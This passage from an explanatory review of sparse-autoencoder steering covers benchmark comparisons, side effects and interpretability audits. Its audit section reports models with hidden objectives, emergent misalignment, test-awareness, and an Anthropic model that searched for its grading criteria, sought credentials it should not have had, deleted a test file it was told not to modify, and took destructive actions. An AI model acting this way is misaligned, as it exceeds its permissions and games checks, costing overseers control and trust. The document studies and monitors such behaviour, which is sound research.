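Steering the queries and optimising the edit produced most of the improvement on safe paths, and the SAE added less than one percentage point. On a second task, giving feedback on students' code at six levels of cognitive complexity, the SAE version had the best AxBench-style score on five levels. Its lead over the version without an SAE ranged from small (1.399 against 1.389) to moderate (0.764 against 0.697).

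The prompting results are compatible with AxBench's. The prompts relied on worked examples, and all the models had first been fine-tuned on the task, which may have made them less responsive to prompts. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also used small models, which they say follow detailed prompts less reliably than large ones.

### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Nobody trained Gemma to respond sensibly when one of its features is suddenly far more active than normal. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "an exercise in controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products.

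The objection doesn't matter to someone who just wants a model to talk about baseball, because the instruction training comes with the model. A prompt also requires no dictionary, no access to activations and no search for the right strength. AxBench arguably put prompting at a slight disadvantage, since it used one automatically written prompt per concept with no tuning but chose from 14 strengths for each steering method.

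The objection is stronger if the aim is to test a label. If turning up a "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, that is evidence about the feature, whether or not a prompt would have worked better. The feature should then be compared with other features at similar strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen's random features partly provide this comparison, and they did much worse than the selected ones.

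The objection also doesn't explain why SAE features scored lower in AxBench than directions found by the difference of means and ReFT-r1. Steering with those directions also changes the model's activations in ways that didn't occur during its original training. Both methods used labelled examples, which the basic SAE method lacks, but choosing SAE features with the same examples didn't help.

The comparison may also depend on model size. From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, the average score for prompting rose from 0.71 to 1.07, while the average for ReFT-r1 fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Two models from 2024 are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that the gap between steering and prompting narrows as models get better at following instructions.

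AxBench leaves out the situations where prompting is most likely to work poorly. It tests only whether a method can add an already named concept to a short answer. It doesn't test removing a concept, controlling a model whose user is trying to override the prompt, or expressing something hard to put into words. Wu and colleagues mention attempts to override a prompt as one reason to look for alternatives, but their results can't show whether steering would resist them any better.

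## How reliable steering is, and what else it changes

A steering vector that works well on average can still fail on a particular prompt. Suppose a vector raises the probability of a polite answer by 30 percentage points on 70 of 100 prompts and lowers it by 20 points on the other 30. The average gain is 15 points. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that the effects of real steering vectors vary between inputs, and that on some inputs the effect is the opposite of the one intended.

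### Why one direction has different effects

Adding a fixed vector changes the activation by the same amount on every input, so the differences must arise in the later layers. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured them with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They took SAE features from the middle of Gemma-2-2B and removed one at a time in many different contexts. For each context c, they computed

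Δ_c = (token scores without the feature) − (token scores with the feature)

Both runs use the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, so they differ only in whether the feature is present. The simplest test is the average cosine similarity between the Δs of every pair of contexts, which is close to 1 if the feature has one consistent effect. Other tests detect less obvious patterns, such as effects that lie along one line but sometimes point in opposite directions, or effects that vary along only a few directions.

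Very few features had one consistent effect. To explain this, Hoang and colleagues borrow a distinction from programming. A *value-like* feature represents fixed information, such as the country a city is in. A *pointer-like* feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one of their tasks, the model sees a string of random words, then part of the string again, and has to give the word that came next. If that word is "enlarged" in one prompt and "find" in another, a feature that helps with copying should promote "enlarged" in the first and "find" in the second. No single direction in the token scores can describe both effects. The effects of pointer-like features were mostly spread across many directions, while those of value-like features more often stayed within a few, though usually more than one.

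The model still depends on the pointer-like features. In one task, it had to learn from the prompt which label goes with which trigger words. Removing nine of these features together, from a TopK dictionary, cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A researcher could therefore identify a feature correctly, show that the model needs it, and still be unable to steer the model reliably with it.

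This experiment removed features at their natural strengths, at one layer of one small model. Steering usually adds a much longer vector, which might push different inputs in more similar directions.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) studies adding directions instead of removing them, using 300 features in each of four models. It measures *stability* as the average of |cos(Δ_c, Δ̄)|, where Δ_c is now the change in token scores that steering causes in context c, and Δ̄ is the average change across contexts. On new text, stability was 0.80–0.88 in Pythia-70M, 0.54–0.61 in GPT-2 small, and only about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A cosine of 0.2 is an angle of 78 degrees, so in the two larger models the effect in one context is only weakly aligned with the average effect.

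Pythia had 1 layer after the steered one, GPT-2 had 4, Gemma had 13 and Llama had 15. If each later layer makes the effect depend more on the context, stability should fall roughly in that order, though the models also differ in many other ways.

### How the effect grows with strength

The effect of steering also depends on how likely the behaviour was to begin with. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering and examples in the prompt as two ways of changing the model's belief in a concept. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the behaviour followed an S-shaped curve as the prompt included more examples, and steering shifted the curve. A simple formula with these properties is

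p = 1/(1 + e^−z), with z = b + a·m + c·N^k

where p is the probability of the behaviour, m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants to fit. Suppose steering adds 2 to z. If z was −4, the probability rises from 2% to 12%. If z was 0, it rises from 50% to 88%, and if z was 4, from 98.2% to 99.8%. The same strength can therefore look useless on one prompt and powerful on another.

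A curve like this levels off at high strengths, but in practice, steering too strongly also damages the text. In 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic described a "sweet spot" for steering strength. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) report in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that the Anthropic team steered with 29 features and measured accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Strengths between −5 and 5 did not significantly affect accuracy, though it was highest with no steering.

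Ronge and colleagues object that a feature could pass this test by having no effect on anything. A useful sweet spot is a range of strengths that change the target behaviour enough while preserving general ability. If a feature needs a strength of 7 to change the behaviour and ability declines beyond 5, there is no such range. O'Brien and colleagues found this kind of conflict in 2024 when they amplified refusal features. According to Duan, the intended safety behaviour improved but unrelated abilities got worse. That is a serious drawback if the steering is always on, because most users make harmless requests.

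Ronge and colleagues also reproduced Anthropic's basic feature results on Llama 3.1 8B, using Llama Scope dictionaries. A coffee feature at a strength of 2 changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Other features had less predictable effects. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5 but tea at 6 and 8, by which point the grammar was starting to fail. A feature whose label mentioned pigeons made the model name the American robin at every strength they report.

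Steering also affected unrelated words that share letters with the target. One feature labelled "references to coffee" actually responded to the letters "coff". When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral.

These examples come from single completions with a fixed random seed. A small change to the probabilities can alter which word the model samples, so a random direction might also have turned baseball into soccer. Ronge and colleagues don't claim that their examples are representative. They argue, reasonably, that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to use steering for safety. But estimating how often steering fails requires many repetitions and a control.

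### A disclaimer that becomes another voice

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen test features alone and in groups, at several strengths, and compare them with random directions. They call the resulting table of conditions and strengths a *steering grid*. They use the assistant versions of three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the tests use the same six prompts. Three invite introspection, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", and three are practical tasks: a recipe for tomato soup, an explanation of a car engine, and instructions for changing a flat tyre.

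One Qwen feature got the label "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it most strongly tended to begin with statements like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers steered with this feature while Qwen answered eight questions about its identity, generating 96 answers at each steering strength. For comparison, Qwen's activations at this layer average about 1,577 in length.

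| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers the standard check flags as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Variety of words, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Turning the feature up made disclaimers rarer. At a strength of 500, the model instead tended to write philosophically about the nature of thought. The label describes what the feature detects but not the effect of turning it up, the same gap Arad and colleagues found. Most of the philosophical answers were also badly repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 had a normal variety of words and no repeated five-word phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

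In a cleaner example from Gemma, steering a similar feature at a strength of −200 made the model speak as "we" in all 36 answers, up from 5.6% without steering. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the text was about as varied as normal. The new voice only partly replaced the old one, since most answers still included a disclaimer. Even so, nobody could have predicted the shift to "we" from the feature's label.

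Nobody knows how common such switches are. The researchers searched 50 Qwen features for more of them, generating 12,000 outputs. Their rule flagged one feature, which was producing garbled text. This is weak evidence that switches are rare, because Qwen's text is already repetitive at the steering strengths that change its style, and the rule would have missed the disclaimer feature.

### Several features at once, and random directions

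Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three Qwen features together: the disclaimer feature, one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. At a strength of −500, suppressing just the philosophy feature left answers to the practical tasks intact, but suppressing all three often produced the outline of an answer filled in with nonsense. One soup recipe was titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and had made-up codes for quantities. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs, including 4 of the 12 recipes.

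However, three vectors added together are longer than one. The dot products between these directions are −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so the length of their sum is

√(3 + 2(−0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)) ≈ 1.91

At a strength of −500, the combined vector therefore has a length of about 955, so a fair comparison is with a single feature or a random direction at a strength of about 1,000. At these strengths, all three kinds of steering made Qwen's activations 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as normal, with a cosine similarity of 0.64 to the originals. The table compares the damage at similar vector lengths. "Broken" means that the standard check flagged the text, usually because it was looping.

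| Test | Three features | One feature | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, suppressing: invented codes | 9.7% | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| Qwen, suppressing: broken text | 4.2% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Gemma, strengthening: broken practical answers | 58.3% | 38.9% (vector 16% longer) | 1.7% |
| Llama, suppressing: broken practical answers | 20.8% | 12.5% | 0% |

In the Gemma and Llama tests, the feature directions did far more damage than random directions, so the size of the change can't explain the extra damage. Suppressing the Gemma features, however, caused no more damage than random directions did. In Qwen, invented codes were much more common with the three features, but broken text was more common with random directions. Random directions are still a useful comparison, but they also cut the variety of words to 0.65 of normal, exactly as much as the single feature did.

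The evidence that the features have to be suppressed *together* is weaker. Suppressing a single feature also did serious damage in Gemma and Llama when its vector was about as long as the combined one. In Qwen, the confidence intervals for 9.7% and 1.1% overlap slightly.

A further control supports a special role for these three Qwen features. The researchers suppressed five other sets of three features with nearly the same combined length. None of the 360 outputs contained invented codes, but 8–54% were broken, depending on the set. Suppressing features evidently damages outputs easily, but whether it produces invented codes seems to depend on which features are suppressed.

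### Damage that standard checks miss

The standard check flags an output if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word six times in a row, or contains a long run of a single character. It misses text that repeats whole phrases. If a model writes "I ponder the nature of thought" four times, no word appears twice in a row, but only 6 of the 24 words are distinct. The variety score in the tables above is based on this ratio, which is 0.25 here.

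The two measures can give very different results. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strengthened the three Qwen features together at 500, the standard check flagged none of the practical answers. But those answers had 35% of the normal variety of words, and none passed the stricter test for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary.

Another common check measures the unsteered model's loss on the steered text, which is higher when the text is harder to predict. This can favour the wrong outputs, because repetition is easier to predict than a real change of voice. The garbled text from the 50-feature search had an average loss per token only 1.3 times that of normal text, while the philosophical answers had 6.8 times the normal loss. A filter that discarded high-loss text would have kept the garbled text and removed the few fluent philosophical answers.

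A variety score can also miss broken text, because a string of random words would score very well. One of the five other sets of Qwen features produced broken text in 54.2% of outputs but had a variety score of 1.17. The researchers have not yet compared any of these measures with people's ratings. For now, it makes sense to use several checks and read a sample of the outputs. Benchmarks in which a language model rates fluency, such as AxBench, should catch more of this damage than rules that look only for loops.

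### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every feature at every strength takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict which ones are likely to have side effects. Duan does this with statistics that don't require steering, including how close a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary, which features tend to be active with it, and how strongly it directly promotes particular tokens. A regression fitted on some features then ranks the others by their predicted side effects.

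The table compares the two ends of this ranking on new text. Side effects are the average number of later features that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the token scores. They are comparable only within a model. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Model | Stability, clean vs messy | Side effects, clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 0.682 vs 0.707* |
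| GPT-2 small | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 3.486 vs 4.010 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs 0.214* | 0.433 vs 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 vs 0.212* | 0.209 vs 0.281 |

The rankings are informative, but the benefit is modest. In Llama, features that looked clean had about a quarter fewer side effects than those that looked messy, but their effects were no more consistent between contexts. The most informative statistic also differed between models, so anyone using this method on a new model would first have to steer with a sample of its features to find out which statistic to use.

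The main tests used a strength of 1, much weaker than most practical steering. Llama's activations have a length of about 35 in the layer that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used, so a vector of length 1 would be about 3% as long. In GPT-2, the advantage in side effects was already smaller at a strength of 2.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the lowest steering strength at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary generally needed less strength. The rank correlation between closeness and required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, −0.29 at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation helps to decide which features to try first, but it doesn't predict the actual strength needed.

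Khan and colleagues' explanation is that steering along one direction also raises the readings along its neighbours, as in the earlier example of overlapping directions. This helps if the neighbours also promote refusal, but they could promote something unwanted instead. Duan found that features in GPT-2 with close neighbours disturbed more of the later features. The features that need the least strength may therefore have the most side effects. Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects, so this remains to be tested.

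### What better selection and tuning have fixed

Researchers have become better at avoiding directions that don't work, by choosing features for their effect on the output and taking activations from better-chosen tokens. Tuning the strength separately for each feature also prevents many cases of steering too weakly or too strongly.

Selection and tuning help less with variation between inputs. No choice of strength will make a copying feature promote the same word in every prompt, and tuning on one set of prompts won't show that the effect reverses on another. An edit that adapts to the current text addresses this variation more directly. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas's query steering does this, but they tested it only on two narrow tasks.

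Steering with several features at once is also still a problem. Fifty features form 19,600 sets of three, far too many to test in advance, so anyone who combines features should at least test the exact combination they plan to use.

### What a reliability claim should report

Anyone claiming that steering is reliable should report how often it worked, did nothing and had the opposite effect, using inputs that played no part in choosing the direction or the strength. The number of different prompts also matters, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. For the 87.5% disclaimer rate above, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give a 95% confidence interval of 79–93% if all 96 answers count as independent, and 77–97% when they allow for there being only eight prompts. Even zero failures in 45 outputs is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 8%.

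A claim that steering works should also include the model's performance on unrelated tasks at the same steering strength. If a developer measures success at a strength of 8 and general ability at 3, there may be no single strength that gives both results. Some of the tasks should require long answers, because a multiple-choice test could miss repetitive writing.

Finally, the claim should include the same measurements for many random directions that change the activations' length and angle as much as the feature does. Many are needed because any single one might overlap with something important. Suppose a tennis feature makes the model name tennis on 120 of 200 new prompts, changes nothing on 75 and makes tennis less likely on 5, while accuracy on unrelated tasks falls from 70% to 66%. If the random directions produce tennis on 1% of prompts and also reduce accuracy to 66%, the success is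 specific to the feature, and the lost accuracy probably comes from the size of the change.

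## Use in audits and products

Investigators can use features to generate hypotheses. If a feature for deception activates while a model works, they can read the transcript to check what happened, so a wrong label wastes only some time. Developers can also treat the absence of worrying features as evidence that a model is safe. This is much riskier, because a gap in the dictionary looks the same as good behaviour.

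### A blind audit

In March 2025, Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover a language model's hidden objective. Its researchers had trained the model to please reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training), even where their scores were mistaken. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The successful teams' methods included SAE features, searches of the training data and conversations designed to expose odd behaviour. The fourth team could only talk to the model.

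The exercise shows that people with enough access can find a planted objective, but not how much the SAE features helped, because the successful teams also had the training data. That data included invented documents about the reward models' mistakes, and the teams could have found these documents with a text search. Measuring the features' contribution would require comparison teams with the same data but no SAE. It would also require more than four teams, because some investigators are better than others.

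### OpenAI's persona feature

Features were more clearly useful for explaining a result from early 2025. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or cars has the same effect. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

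To find out why, they compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 test questions and kept the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose average activity had risen most.
2. They added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o and measured how often its answers became malicious. They adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.
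3. They subtracted the directions of the ten most effective features from the fine-tuned models, to see whether malicious answers became rarer.
4. They read the texts that most activated these ten features.

The most effective feature was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features responded to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. Strengthening a villainous character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, along with the rest of that character's behaviour.

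Steering worked in both directions, which is good evidence that the toxic persona feature contributes to the misbehaviour, but the feature does not fully explain it. Strengthening the feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature for satire did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

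The change in this feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others, but the result is less impressive because the researchers had selected features that became more active in nine of those misaligned models. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks provided better evidence. It scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but the feature had become more active, and the model had become more deceptive on other tests.

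The feature could also give early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, its activity had risen substantially, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score first rose at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Harmless training data, such as crime novels with convincing villains, might also trigger an alarm based on this feature, so a developer would need to measure the false alarm rate before relying on it.

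Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was fairly easy, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it with a set of test questions, and were looking for the effects of a brief, narrow round of training. When they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the top 100, so someone reading those 100 features might have suspected a problem without knowing what to look for. The researchers don't know whether the steering step would work without a known behaviour to measure.

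The main finding has held up in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared features before and after harmful fine-tuning in four open-weight models. Features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features for safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits OpenAI's explanation, though finding documents that match a feature doesn't prove that those documents created it.

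### Monitoring a model during training

Developers publish system cards to report a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the company's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability. For Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic listed SAE features and attribution graphs among its practical tools for investigating behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, describes a much larger effort.

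Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and picked out features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. The company regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was just reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

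This sorting matters because a top-1% threshold flags many ordinary transcripts. If Anthropic monitored 50 unrelated features, each with its own top-1% threshold, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for its grading criteria while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. In another, the model was asked to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. Anthropic worried that rewarding this workaround could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

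In both cases, the feature led people to a transcript they could judge for themselves. Anthropic sometimes fixed the training problems it found this way. It never trained the model directly on the feature activations, so it avoided the "Most Forbidden Technique" problem raised about Steerling-8B. The card doesn't give the share of serious problems the monitoring missed.

### Changing behaviour to find its causes

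Anthropic also used steering to investigate why an earlier version of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before such an action and let the model continue, with and without steering. Directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions for frustration, paranoia, caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect.

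Surprisingly, steering the model to be calmer made it more dangerous. The researchers tried many directions and report the ones with reliable effects, so the reported results are somewhat selected. But the same pattern appeared without steering. The positive emotion directions were more active before destructive actions than before comparable harmless steps.

Steering a feature for "unsafe and risky code" had even less intuitive effects. In one transcript, the model had searched for login credentials that it wasn't supposed to have. Suppressing the feature stopped the search, because the option no longer came up and the model carried on by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced such searches, because the model refused them as dangerous. In some other transcripts, moderate strengthening made misbehaviour more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. A developer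 therefore couldn't tell from the label alone whether to strengthen or suppress the feature. Anthropic thinks such features represent both the action and its wrongness.

In another experiment, Anthropic took an early version of Mythos Preview and suppressed directions associated with recognising a test. The model then cooperated more with misuse, while the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were small. Random directions had little effect by comparison.

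Anthropic had found much the same in Opus 4.6 and offered two interpretations. The first is that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, because it notices when it is being tested. The second is that the model may recognise misuse partly by noticing something artificial about a request, which it would also do in real use. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz comments that the second idea shouldn't be very hard to test. Until someone tests it, we can't tell from the experiment how much the tests understate the risk.

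### When the instruments disagree

Another Anthropic tool, the *activation verbalizer*, is an earlier version of Mythos Preview trained to describe an activation in words. In many replies that didn't mention a test, it detected signs that Mythos Preview recognised one. In the automated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed such awareness, spoken or unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real coding sessions, only 7 of about 2,700 turns showed it. But the verbalizer can invent details, and its results correlated only weakly with those from a concept direction for the same awareness, computed as a difference of means.

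In one training transcript, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens, yet no SAE feature for graders was active. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn the feature. That is plausible, but if so, the absence of an active feature is hard to interpret in other cases too.

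For example, the model once saw the answer to its task because its database search was too broad. This may well have been an accident, since features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared. Anthropic takes the absence of worrying features during the search as a sign of an accident, but that is much weaker evidence, because an SAE that can lack a feature for graders can also lack one for whatever a deliberate search would involve.

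Active features also need careful interpretation. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicate that the model is aware when its reckless actions are transgressive. "Aware" could mean that the model represents the action as risky, or that it judges the action to be wrong and does it anyway. In the credentials case from Mythos Preview, Anthropic found evidence of the first but no clear evidence of the second.

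Anthropic also had trouble explaining how training had changed Mythos Preview's behaviour. The effects of individual features often changed during training, so a rise in a feature's activity didn't explain a rise in bad behaviour. In some cases, searching the text of the training data worked better because it found examples that had rewarded almost the same behaviour. All of these analyses used early versions of the model, which may differ from the final one.

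### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

In October 2025, the Japanese company Rakuten began using SAE features to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, so it could filter them out. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* calls this the first known business use of SAEs to guard a language model. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built the system with Rakuten, and the two companies reported the results themselves.

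A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message alongside the main model. An SAE with 32,768 features encodes the small model's activations at layer 12, and a classifier uses the features to label each token. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the classifier on invented messages, then tested it on real ones in English and Japanese.

| Alternative | How it compared with the SAE classifier |
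|---|---|
| Classifier on the raw activations | Found less of the personal data in real messages |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa, a smaller language model | Found as many items exactly, and more items at least partly |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | F1 score of 51%, against 96% |
| Prompted GPT-5 Mini | Similar accuracy at about 10 times the cost |
| Prompted Claude Opus 4.1 | Similar accuracy at about 500 times the cost |

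The first result is the most surprising, because SAE classifiers had usually done worse than classifiers on raw activations. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including the large difference between invented and real messages, the Japanese text, and the task of labelling single tokens instead of whole prompts. In a separate test on invented messages, the SAE classifier had no advantage when all the text was English. The advantage may therefore be real but limited to certain conditions.

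The comparison with prompted Llama shows that a model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reveal. But it compares a trained classifier with an untrained prompt, so DeBERTa is the fairer comparison. A partial match means finding at least half of an item's tokens, so DeBERTa left fewer items completely or mostly undetected, which matters a great deal for a privacy filter. Goodfire argues for the SAE mainly on convenience, because once the small model is running, adding another classifier takes almost no extra compute and doesn't disturb the existing ones.

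Rakuten's system reads activations without changing them, which avoids the side effects of steering. There is much less public evidence about steering in products. Golden Gate Claude was available for only a day, and the published results for Steerling-8B come from company tests rather than customer use.

### Where laboratories put their effort

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research lower priority in March 2025, partly because of its own probe comparison. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that this result was disheartening but not enough on its own to change the team's direction. Other groups had found similar problems with probing, steering and making models forget information, and most of the successes involved rather artificial tasks. The team argues that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find useful tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods.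 It planned to work more on comparing models before and after training, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length.

The team kept working on SAEs, publishing Gemma Scope 2 later that year, and Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to help with unexplained failures, as in Anthropic's audit. They had used SAE features to quickly discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could identify this kind of flaw about as well. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say it is reasonable to keep working towards better SAEs, as long as nobody confuses the hope for better ones with a belief that current ones work well.

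Wang and colleagues at OpenAI drew a more positive lesson from the persona feature. They say the SAE immediately gave them hypotheses to test and that they made faster progress than with simpler methods. They encourage others to invest in similar tools to build an early-warning system for unexpected misbehaviour.

Peng and colleagues distinguish two uses of SAEs, and DeepMind and OpenAI were mostly judging different ones. DeepMind tested whether SAEs could detect something it had already defined, while OpenAI wanted to explain behaviour it didn't understand. However, OpenAI's claim about speed rests on its researchers' experience, not a controlled comparison. Anthropic's blind audit could be adapted to test that claim by giving some teams an SAE and others only simpler tools, then measuring how long each team takes to find the hidden objective.
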